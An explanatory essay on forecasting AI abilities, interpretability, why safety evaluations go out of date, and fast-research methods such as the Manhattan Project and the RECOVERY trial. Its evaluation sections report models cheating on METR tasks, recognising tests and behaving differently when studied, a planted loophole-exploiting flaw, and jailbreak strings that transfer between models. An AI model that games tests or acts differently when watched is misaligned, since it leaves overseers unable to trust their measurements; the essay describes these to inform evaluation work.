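The scaling law predicted that Chinchilla's loss would be about 1% lower than Gopher's, but it could not have predicted how much better Chinchilla would do on exam-style questions, or in which subjects. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. A group of 73 experienced forecasters had expected the best model to score 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla exceeded that more than a year earlier. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

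One reason is that a rare skill barely affects the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.00004, which is too little to notice, even though the model has gained a new skill. Biderman and colleagues cite recent evidence that this happens in practice. When researchers split the loss by type of text, they found sudden improvements in particular skills that weren't visible in the smooth overall curve.

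Another problem is that a model's score on a task with several steps can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the underlying improvement was gradual. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, its chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power. A model that gets each step right half the time will succeed in 0.1% of its attempts. At 80% accuracy per step it will succeed in 11%, and at 95% in 60%. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models "emergent."

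Better measurements can remove some of these surprises, but not all of them. A researcher who tracked the accuracy of single steps would have seen the improvement coming. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which scores fall with size and then recover. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

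According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size and design. A developer can therefore use loss to compare the abilities of two such models. But developers can't use this result to predict which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has reached yet, and it may not hold if the training data changes.

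*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecasts instead of assuming that every task follows a formula of a known shape. This may well produce better predictions, but it would also give researchers a second neural network to explain.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Before training a model, developers have to choose a step size (how far each weight moves at a time) and many other settings. A bad choice can ruin the training run, and training a large model repeatedly to find the best settings is expensive. Developers would like to tune the settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. This fails with the usual methods because the best step size changes with the network's width, the number of artificial neurons in each layer.

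Wider networks need smaller training steps because each neuron adds up a contribution from every neuron in the layer before it. In a network 16 times as wide, that means 16 times as many contributions. A training step pushes the weights in a coordinated direction, so the changes reinforce each other, and the same step size alters the neuron's total by about 16 times as much. Making the step 16 times smaller for those weights compensates for this. If a step size of 0.004 worked best at a width of 256, developers would use 0.00025 at a width of 4,096.

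The random starting weights need a different correction. Some of their contributions are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the width. In this example, the starting weights should be four times smaller.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a consistent set of such corrections for the whole network, called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on language models of various widths. The best step size fell as the models got wider under the usual method, but stayed nearly constant under μP. The experimenters could therefore find it on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train.

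μP is one of the few products of theory that developers can use on large models. Its mathematics describes networks of infinite width, and researchers are still working out why it does so well on real networks, which are much narrower. μP also doesn't predict what a model will learn. A developer could use it to train either a helpful model or a dangerous one, and the best step size might be the same for both.

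### Watching abilities form

Researchers who study training dynamics examine copies of a model saved at different points in training. Their best-known example is the induction head, a mechanism that lets a language model copy from earlier text. Suppose a story mentions Tamsin Okafor and later uses "Tamsin" again. One component has already labelled each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" carries the label "Tamsin". The induction head finds the word labelled "Tamsin" and raises the probability that this word, "Okafor", comes next.

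Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, just as models get much better at using information from their prompts. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines whether this change can be predicted. It reports tests on Pythia, a family of small public models with saved versions from throughout their training. After about 1.07 billion tokens, the score for the labelling component had risen to 0.37, around ten times its baseline, but the induction score was only 0.019 and the models showed almost no ability to copy. By the next saved version, the induction score had jumped to 0.93, and copying had jumped with it. In every family of models tested, the labelling score rose before the ability to copy appeared.

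This is a real forecast, but an easy one in some respects. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the researchers knew which component to watch because others had already worked out how induction heads operate. They wouldn't know what to measure for an ability whose mechanism is unknown. The smallest model also lost much of its induction ability later in training, so a forecast of when an ability will appear may not show whether it will last.

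There are early signs that researchers can also intervene in how models learn. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment on models that suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure. The experimenters changed when this representation developed and confirmed that it leads to a later improvement in grammar. Other work has found that models typically learn the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of triples.

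Even modest findings can be slow to establish, as research on memorisation shows. Pythia's developers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that came late in training, but their first experiments found no such effect. Later researchers confirmed the prediction with better methods. Other experiments suggest that models absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. No theory yet combines these effects.

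### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and 13 colleagues believe that a scientific theory of neural networks is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics, the physics of how forces move objects. The theory would describe how training changes a network's weights and predict broad averages, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They offer five kinds of evidence.

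Mathematicians can already work out exactly how some simplified networks learn, including some that learn suddenly. One example is a network whose output is u × v × x, where x is the input and u and v are weights. During training, u changes at a rate proportional to v, and v changes at a rate proportional to u. If both start near zero, they barely change at first, and then each speeds up the other until the network has learned the task. A larger network of this kind learns the strongest pattern in its data first, in a sudden burst, and then the next strongest.

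Networks are also simpler to analyze when treated as infinitely large. Depending on how its weights scale with width, an infinitely wide network trains in one of two ways. Its internal representations of the data hardly change in "lazy" training, but in "rich" training they adapt to the task, as they do in useful networks. This is part of the reason to prefer μP, which keeps training rich.

Simon and colleagues also point to simple laws that researchers discovered by measurement. Scaling laws are the most famous, but a law about curvature shows better what they have in mind. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½sw², where w is a weight's distance from that point and s measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is sw, so with a step size of η one training step gives

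new w = w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If the curvature s is greater than 2/η, the bracket is less than −1 and each step overshoots by more than the one before, so training should diverge. In real networks trained on all their data at every step, however, the curvature rises to about 2/η and stays there. Researchers have since explained that this happens because overshooting pushes the network towards regions where the loss curves less, and they can closely predict the path the weights take.

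They also note that researchers are learning to separate the effects of different training settings, as with μP, which leaves a simpler process to explain. Their last piece of evidence is that networks of different designs often learn similar things. For example, image generators built in different ways can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If very different networks behave alike, a theory may not need to account for most of their differences. But some apparent similarities between networks' internal representations depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

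Simon and colleagues acknowledge that developers still find their training methods mostly by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They add that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponents of realistic scaling laws. Researchers can measure a and b, but they can't calculate them in advance from the data and the network's design.

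Many researchers doubt that such a theory is possible or worth the effort. A common objection is that clever people have failed to find one after decades of trying. Simon and colleagues answer that the systems most worth explaining are recent, that experiments are now cheap and quick, and that many physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the field. They add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. That is a fair reason to keep trying, but it is discouraging if the theory is needed by 2030.

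Another objection is that theorists understand only toy networks, which are nothing like large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that extending the theory to large models will take considerable time, but argue that partial theories can still help, as scaling laws and μP already do. This seems right, although all their examples make training cheaper or more efficient. A better understanding of step sizes could even leave less time for safety research by speeding up work on the next model.

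The objection most relevant to safety is that a theory of weights is too detailed to explain a model's overall behaviour, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They think all three are necessary, but they acknowledge that learning mechanics is the furthest from questions about personality and goals. Even a complete theory of learning mechanics might not let researchers tell whether a model is lying.

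Some critics say that researchers need a theory of data instead, since much of what a network learns reflects patterns in its training text. Simon and colleagues agree that data is important but also want a theory of how networks learn from it. Others would leave the theory to AI. Simon and colleagues reply that human scientists will probably work with AI on the breakthroughs, and that people will need a theory they can understand if they want to oversee AI systems.

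They end with ten open questions, including how to calculate the exponents of scaling laws, and expect a theory to answer them in the next decade, so even these optimists don't promise answers before about 2036. They make a fairly strong case that a theory is emerging, but it is mostly a theory of training. A theory that could guarantee a model's honesty would have to build on a theory of training, and would presumably come later.

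### Features, circuits and an "MRI for AI"

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained model mean. Examining individual neurons, the obvious first step, mostly failed for language models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that a few neurons responded to a single recognisable concept, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated ones.

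A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons can hold far more than 1,000 patterns that barely overlap, and the concepts don't interfere much with each other as long as only a few are active at once. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

To untangle the patterns, they train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes x, the list of neuron activities at some point in the model, and turns it into a much longer list of numbers, f. It then tries to rebuild x from f. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

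(squared difference between x and the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in f)

The first part rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards using as few numbers as possible, with λ setting how much the second part matters. Each number in f that corresponds to a recognisable concept is a feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One represented hesitation, and another represented kinds of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

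Researchers can also turn features up or down. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model wrote about the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects the model's output.

A circuit is a group of features that influence one another. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The researchers can see that the model used an intermediate step and did not simply recall a stored answer. According to Amodei, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, though he expects there are millions.

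In a more practical test, one team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hopes this will lead to an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal whether a model has serious problems, such as tending to lie or seek power. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that researchers would reach that point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worried that progress might be too slow, since he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027.

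Anthropic's target date is close, but two reviews from 2026 suggest that published research is still some way from the goal. Simon and colleagues call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that depends heavily on human judgement. Researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of a feature. More worryingly, Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can find plausible-looking features in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some of the features researchers find may therefore reflect patterns in the text or the researchers' own expectations, and reveal little about how the model works.

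Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers can also find different features in the same model. Circuits are somewhat more stable. A study of models of different sizes at different stages of training found that the overall mechanisms were consistent, although the neurons involved kept changing. An explanation of the mechanisms may therefore apply to the next model, but a map of individual neurons probably won't.

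To show that a scan meets Anthropic's goal of finding most problems, researchers would also have to know how many problems there are. They can count the flaws they planted, but a scan that finds nine out of ten of those might still miss a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

### Whether to aim for complete understanding

Simon and colleagues describe a recent split among interpretability researchers between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific explanation of how models work, and a pragmatic camp, which mainly wants tools for particular problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team sided with the pragmatic camp in December 2025. It announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models, and that it would choose problems that mattered for safety and judge its methods by whether they helped on tasks with measurable results.

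The case for the pragmatic approach is easy to see. Finding 30 million features took a lot of work, and Amodei himself asks what people would do with a complete list. If a simple detector can catch a model that is about to give dangerous advice, developers can use it without understanding the other billion concepts. Pragmatic researchers also find out fairly quickly whether an idea works.

The main argument for the ambitious programme is that developers can only test a tool on problems they already know about. A detector that works on today's lies might fail on a more capable model that lies in a different way, and nobody would know why. Biderman and colleagues' criticism of interpretability research also supports the programme. They say most of this research describes what a finished model does without explaining why training produced that behaviour, so it gives little help to anyone who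 wants the next model to turn out differently.

How to divide the effort depends partly on the deadline. A company that has to decide next year whether to release a model can't wait for a complete explanation, but a modest tool might help it. A complete explanation matters more for designing systems with guaranteed properties, and by Amodei's forecast even a reliable scan could take until 2035. Researchers can test the ambitious camp's claims before then. If an explanation identifies a mechanism, they should be able to use it to predict how the model will behave in situations they didn't study. Explanations that keep passing such tests would be worth the extra years of research.

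### What nobody can predict before training

Biderman and colleagues say that researchers still can't predict, without training a large model, which sentences it will memorise, even if they know every sentence in the training data and the exact order in which the model will process them. They have tried making predictions from smaller models and partly trained ones, but neither was good enough. This matters for privacy because the memorised sentences could include someone's medical records.

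Developers also can't work out in advance which cultures a model will misrepresent, or how that will change as the model gets larger. Repeating the same training procedure doesn't always give the same result. When a model is close to acquiring an ability, copies that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different rules. They may all do well on the training examples but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. A forecast for such a model would have to give probabilities, and researchers would need many expensive training runs to check it.

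Later training makes prediction even harder. The scaling law covers only the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and each later stage can strengthen or weaken what the model learned before. For example, training a model even on harmless examples can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

Predictions about neural networks mostly apply only to networks and data much like the ones already studied. Nguyen contrasts this with physics, where the gravity that makes an apple fall also holds the Moon in its orbit. A company therefore has to train a new kind of model and test it to find out whether it will deceive people.

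## Why findings about AI systems go out of date

If developers can learn how a new kind of model behaves only by training and testing it, each result describes the models tested at a particular date. Even sound research can be a poor guide to the systems people are using by the time it is published.

### The delay between testing and publishing

Suppose a study takes eight months from the first test to publication, while the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) doubles every four months. During the study, the horizon of the best models grows by a factor of

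2^(length of study ÷ doubling time) = 2^(8 ÷ 4) = 4

With a seven-month doubling time, the factor would be about 2.2. Someone who relies on the study a year after it comes out is 20 months behind the current models, and with a four-month doubling time, the factor over those 20 months is 32.

A biology trial fits the example almost exactly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial began on 26 June 2025 and gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to eight weeks to attempt five tasks without instructions. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

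Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference could be chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and the researchers gave the AI group access to them partway through. It would take another trial to measure how much more useful a model with a fourfold longer horizon on software tasks is in a laboratory, because the gain there isn't necessarily fourfold. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier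 models could do.

So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger or longer trial would give a more precise answer, but it would add to the delay, so the results would probably be about older models.

The success rate of people who had only the internet doesn't depend on the latest model, so later researchers can still use it as a rough baseline. The finding that AI gave little help is the result most likely to go out of date. If one model can do something dangerous, its successors usually can too, but a model's failure is only weak evidence that its successors will fail.

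### Tests that become too easy

A test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. When MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla scored 67.6%, came out in September 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, which left little room for improvement, partly because some of the official answers are wrong.

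Newer tests can stop being useful sooner. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%.

A test can become uninformative even before models reach the top score. METR's collection had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, and the curve it fits to the results shows why this matters. If the curve's steepness k is 1, the formula simplifies to

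P(success) = h / (h + t)

where h is the model's horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. A model with a 32-hour horizon would complete two-thirds of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 128-hour horizon would complete eight-ninths. With nine such tasks, that is six successes against eight. Two lucky results could make one model look four times as capable as it is.

Adding longer tasks, as METR did in January 2026 and again in November, solves this for a while. But someone has to write the tasks and usually has to pay experts to attempt them. A task that takes a person a month is therefore slow and expensive to prepare, and the best models may be able to do it easily by the time it is ready.

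### Choices that change the score

Even with enough hard tasks, researchers have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to R&D World, the estimate of Sol's horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon |
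|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

None of these is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting these attempts as failures could underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed the results for several of the longest tasks, and the interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

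The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 18 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Someone using only that rule could have concluded that progress had stopped.

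The software around a model can matter just as much. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave two scores for the same model on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models, but the other may give a better idea of what customers can get from Astra, so quoting only one score leaves out important information.

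### Programmers who would not work without AI

Sometimes the people in a study change too. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR researchers tested how much AI speeds up skilled programmers. They recruited 16 people who had worked for an average of five years on large software projects whose code is public. These programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug, that took about two hours each. For each job, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

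The programmers had to describe each job before the toss, so they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. The researchers then calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

AI increased the time the programmers took by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Becker and colleagues added that later models might well speed up the same people on the same work.

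METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). This time AI seemed to save the returning programmers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%, but both confidence intervals included no saving. METR considers the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

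One programmer admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose half of a programmer's jobs are like that, and the other half take two hours either way. AI then cuts the average time per job from 11 hours to two, a saving of 82%. If the programmer submits only the jobs that take two hours either way, the trial will show no saving.

The real bias was probably much smaller, since METR thinks it affected a minority of programmers and jobs. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the results and tried to correct for the missing jobs and people. Even with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimated a 20% speed-up, compared with 6% in METR's overall results.

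The trial also had problems that better recruitment wouldn't have fixed. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a single job had taken. Others had changed which jobs they attempted. The trial was designed to measure how much faster someone does a given job with AI, and that was becoming a less useful measure of what AI contributes.

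METR has tried quicker methods. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR researcher collected 5,305 records of seven colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher regards as a soft upper limit on the true benefit. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the effect on the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged themselves in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates.

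Surveys and transcripts can keep up with the models, but they provide weaker evidence than a successful randomised trial. METR is therefore considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign AI access by person instead of by job. That would stop participants from holding back jobs, but even more people might refuse to join.

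### Models that recognise a test

Models can also react to being studied. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore release a model without noticing that it has a dangerous ability.

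OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test or how someone will score it. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, although one might expect a model that knows it is being tested to behave unusually well. OpenAI thinks the difference is partly due to what the models believed the test was for.

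Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But a comparison doesn't show how often a model behaves badly in real use. If one model ignores 10% of warnings in a test and another ignores 5%, the rates in real use might be 4% and 2%, or 20% and 10%. The difference may not matter to a customer choosing between the two, but it matters a lot to a company deciding whether either is safe to release.

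OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations with the users' identities removed. When a task involves other software, a second model has to simulate its replies, and small inconsistencies can reveal that the situation is artificial. Newer models are better at noticing these inconsistencies, so this year's models may recognize a test that was convincing last year, even if nobody has changed it and no model has come close to a perfect score.

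### Who can study the newest models

Researchers outside the companies usually start later and see less of the systems. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, including the model's unedited written reasoning, which helps detect cheating. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. The same condition applied to METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also involved a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may have good reasons to protect confidential details, but readers have to trust that it wouldn't use its veto to hide bad news.

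Most researchers can't study a model until it is released, which adds to the delay before they publish. They can also lose access later. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred academic papers. After researchers complained, it agreed to keep Codex available to them. If a company withdraws a model completely and doesn't release its weights, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments or check whether a surprising result was a mistake.

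Access wouldn't help much without people to use it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, worries that the number of independent evaluators is growing too slowly.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) makes the broader complaint that the tests used to oversee AI come from the same competitive industry as the models. More independent evaluators would help, but less so if they still depend on the companies for access.

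### Whether results survive a change of design

So far, models have improved without becoming a completely different kind of system. A more pessimistic argument is that a change of design could make much of today's safety research irrelevant. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 horses, and disposing of their manure was an urgent problem. Cars removed that problem but brought new ones, such as exhaust fumes, that an expert on manure had no reason to study. Some dangers remained, such as people being run over, but some safety measures for cars, such as airbags, would not have worked on horses.

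Safety researchers could likewise be working on a problem that will disappear, or on a real problem with methods that work only for today's neural networks. An earlier change in AI tests this argument. Around 2017, many safety researchers studied agents that learned by trial and error in simple games. Companies then turned to language models, and much of the detailed work on those agents lost its relevance.

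But some older research proved very useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Developers later used the same approach to train ChatGPT. The problem of cheating has also persisted. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests is recognisably similar.

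These examples make the horse analogy look too pessimistic, but it is easy to identify lasting research in hindsight. In 2017 it would have been hard to predict which lines of research would still matter in ten years.

Regularities shared by many models are another reason for hope. Different networks often learn similar things, and they can also share weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues looked for strings of odd-looking text that made small public models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5, which the researchers hadn't used to find them, but hardly ever on Claude 2. A weakness can therefore carry over to another company's model, but researchers still have to check each one.

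Nearly all these models have the same basic design and learned from similar text, so agreement among them is weak evidence about a system built differently. Evaluators now learn a lot by reading what models write while they reason, but that method would stop working if companies adopted a design that didn't reason in words. Findings about how rewards encourage cheating would be more likely to hold, since they depend less on the system's internal design.

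### Claims with an expiry date

*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026), a comment published by Oxford University in September, calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formal theory of measurement that would let people compare evaluation methods and connect their results to the risk calculations used in engineering. Perrier stresses that what counts as a capability depends on how we choose to measure it, which is hard to dispute after the three estimates for Sol.

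A more immediate step is to check that a test measures what its name suggests. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a checklist that can help. A checklist is quick to use, but it can't keep a good test from becoming too easy.

In the Future of Life Institute profile *Maike Osborne*, the Oxford professor argues that researchers making a safety claim should state how certain they are, what they assume and when the claim expires. Osborne would treat evaluation as a continuing process in which each result updates an existing estimate and helps researchers choose the most useful next test. This could save time because they wouldn't have to start over with every model. But it is difficult because the usual statistical methods assume that what they measure stays the same, while AI systems can learn and may help build their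 successors.

A simple version of an expiry date is easy to calculate. Suppose a company's safeguards are adequate only for models with a horizon below 40 hours, and its best model has a horizon of 10. The time before its models outgrow the safeguards is

doubling time × log₂(40 ÷ 10) = doubling time × 2

If the doubling time is between three and seven months, the safeguards will be adequate for another 6 to 14 months, so a cautious company would reassess them within six months. This works only if the starting measurement is precise. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 66 hours, so a company with that model couldn't have been sure that its safeguards were adequate even on the day of the test.

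## Methods for building understanding under time pressure

It would matter less that safety measurements go out of date within months if researchers could replace them just as quickly. People in other fields have met deadlines by trying rival designs at the same time, testing several treatments in one trial, measuring a quick substitute for the outcome they cared about, and breaking machines on purpose long before they had a theory of them. Each method has worked at least once, though relying on a quick substitute has also led to deaths.

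### Rival designs at the same time

A manager who doesn't know which design will work can try the most promising one first, then another if it fails, or can fund several at once. Trying them in turn is cheaper but takes longer if the first choice is wrong. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) traces the theory of funding several designs at once to economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force in the 1950s. They recommended this approach when scientists know too little to choose with confidence and have no time to try the designs in turn. If time wasn't short, they recommended more background research first.

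Suppose each design has a probability p of working, and one design's failure makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each design independently has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 64% with two designs, 78% with three and 87% with four. A fifth adds only about five percentage points. The RAND economists also concluded that extra designs add little after the third or fourth.

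The main example was the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. One kind of bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium. It is chemically the same as the rest and only about 1% lighter, so separating it is very hard. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to do it. The project eventually used three, and to save time it went from research to full-scale production without building pilot plants.

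One of the Manhattan Project's methods for enriching uranium used magnets, which bend the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. Another pumped uranium gas through fine barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The last, thermal diffusion, relied on lighter molecules drifting towards the hot side of a liquid. The project's managers had left thermal diffusion out of their original plans, and the US Navy developed it separately.

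None of the three was good enough alone. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who explain that the project connected the rival plants in a chain. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to about 0.9%, the gas plant raised it to about 23%, and the magnets raised it to nearly 90%, which was enough for a bomb. The formula above doesn't account for combining partial successes, because it counts each design as either a success or a failure.

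The project nearly had to give up the other kind of bomb, which used plutonium. It had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another inside a gun barrel. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would pick up extra neutrons and turn into a form that could set off the chain reaction too early. The two pieces would then melt before they came together. Measurements on plutonium from a reactor confirmed the problem, and the project abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944, according to the US Department of Energy's history of the project.

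A small group under Seth Neddermeyer had already been working on an alternative called implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from every side at once. It had been a low priority, and in the summer of 1944 it still seemed unlikely to work. But because the work existed, Robert Oppenheimer could reorganise his laboratory around it within weeks. Gillier and Lenfle stress in *Experimenting in the Unknown* that the experimenters lacked adequate theory and instruments. But the experimenters could practise on ordinary metals, so a failed test used up only some explosive and a few days. The laboratory set off the first plutonium device on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after giving up the gun design.

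The project employed more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, over 90% of it for factories and bomb material. Few countries could have paid for that. Britain had done important early theoretical work but couldn't afford a full programme while it was fighting to survive, according to a Department of Energy history (2010).

Money would have been much less useful without the physics. The official 1945 report, which Lenfle quotes, says that by 1940 scientists generally knew the main facts about fission and several possible routes to a chain reaction. The theory was full of gaps, and equally able physicists made conflicting predictions from it, but they could still use it to choose the few routes that justified building a factory.

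### Several treatments in one trial

Doctors treating COVID-19 in early 2020 had many candidate drugs and no reliable evidence about any of them. The usual approach is a separate trial for each drug, with its own patients, staff and paperwork. Researchers at the University of Oxford instead set up one trial, called RECOVERY, to test several drugs at once and drop or add drugs as results came in.

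The researchers running the RECOVERY trial started writing its plan on 9 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*). On 16 June, 14 weeks after they started writing and less than 13 weeks after they enrolled the first patient, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

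A computer randomly assigned each patient to one of four drugs or to usual care alone, with two patients on usual care alone for every one on a given drug. All four drugs could share most of one comparison group. Four separate trials, each with 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care alone, would need 24,000 people, while a single trial with a fully shared comparison group would need 12,000.

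The researchers chose those numbers in May, when they knew that about 25% of patients were dying within 28 days. They wanted to be able to detect a drug that cut deaths by a fifth, to 20%. The typical error from chance in the difference between two such groups is

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 2,000 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.011

The typical error is 1.1 percentage points, so a real difference of five points would stand out. With a tenth as many patients, it would be about 3.6 points, and a drug that saved one life in five could easily look useless.

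The trial also moved quickly because it kept paperwork and training short. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-page leaflet for patients, 20 minutes of training for staff, and a one-page form at the start and another at the end. The researchers took much of the remaining information from existing National Health Service (NHS) records. Busy hospitals could therefore take part, and at the April peak they enrolled more than 400 patients a day.

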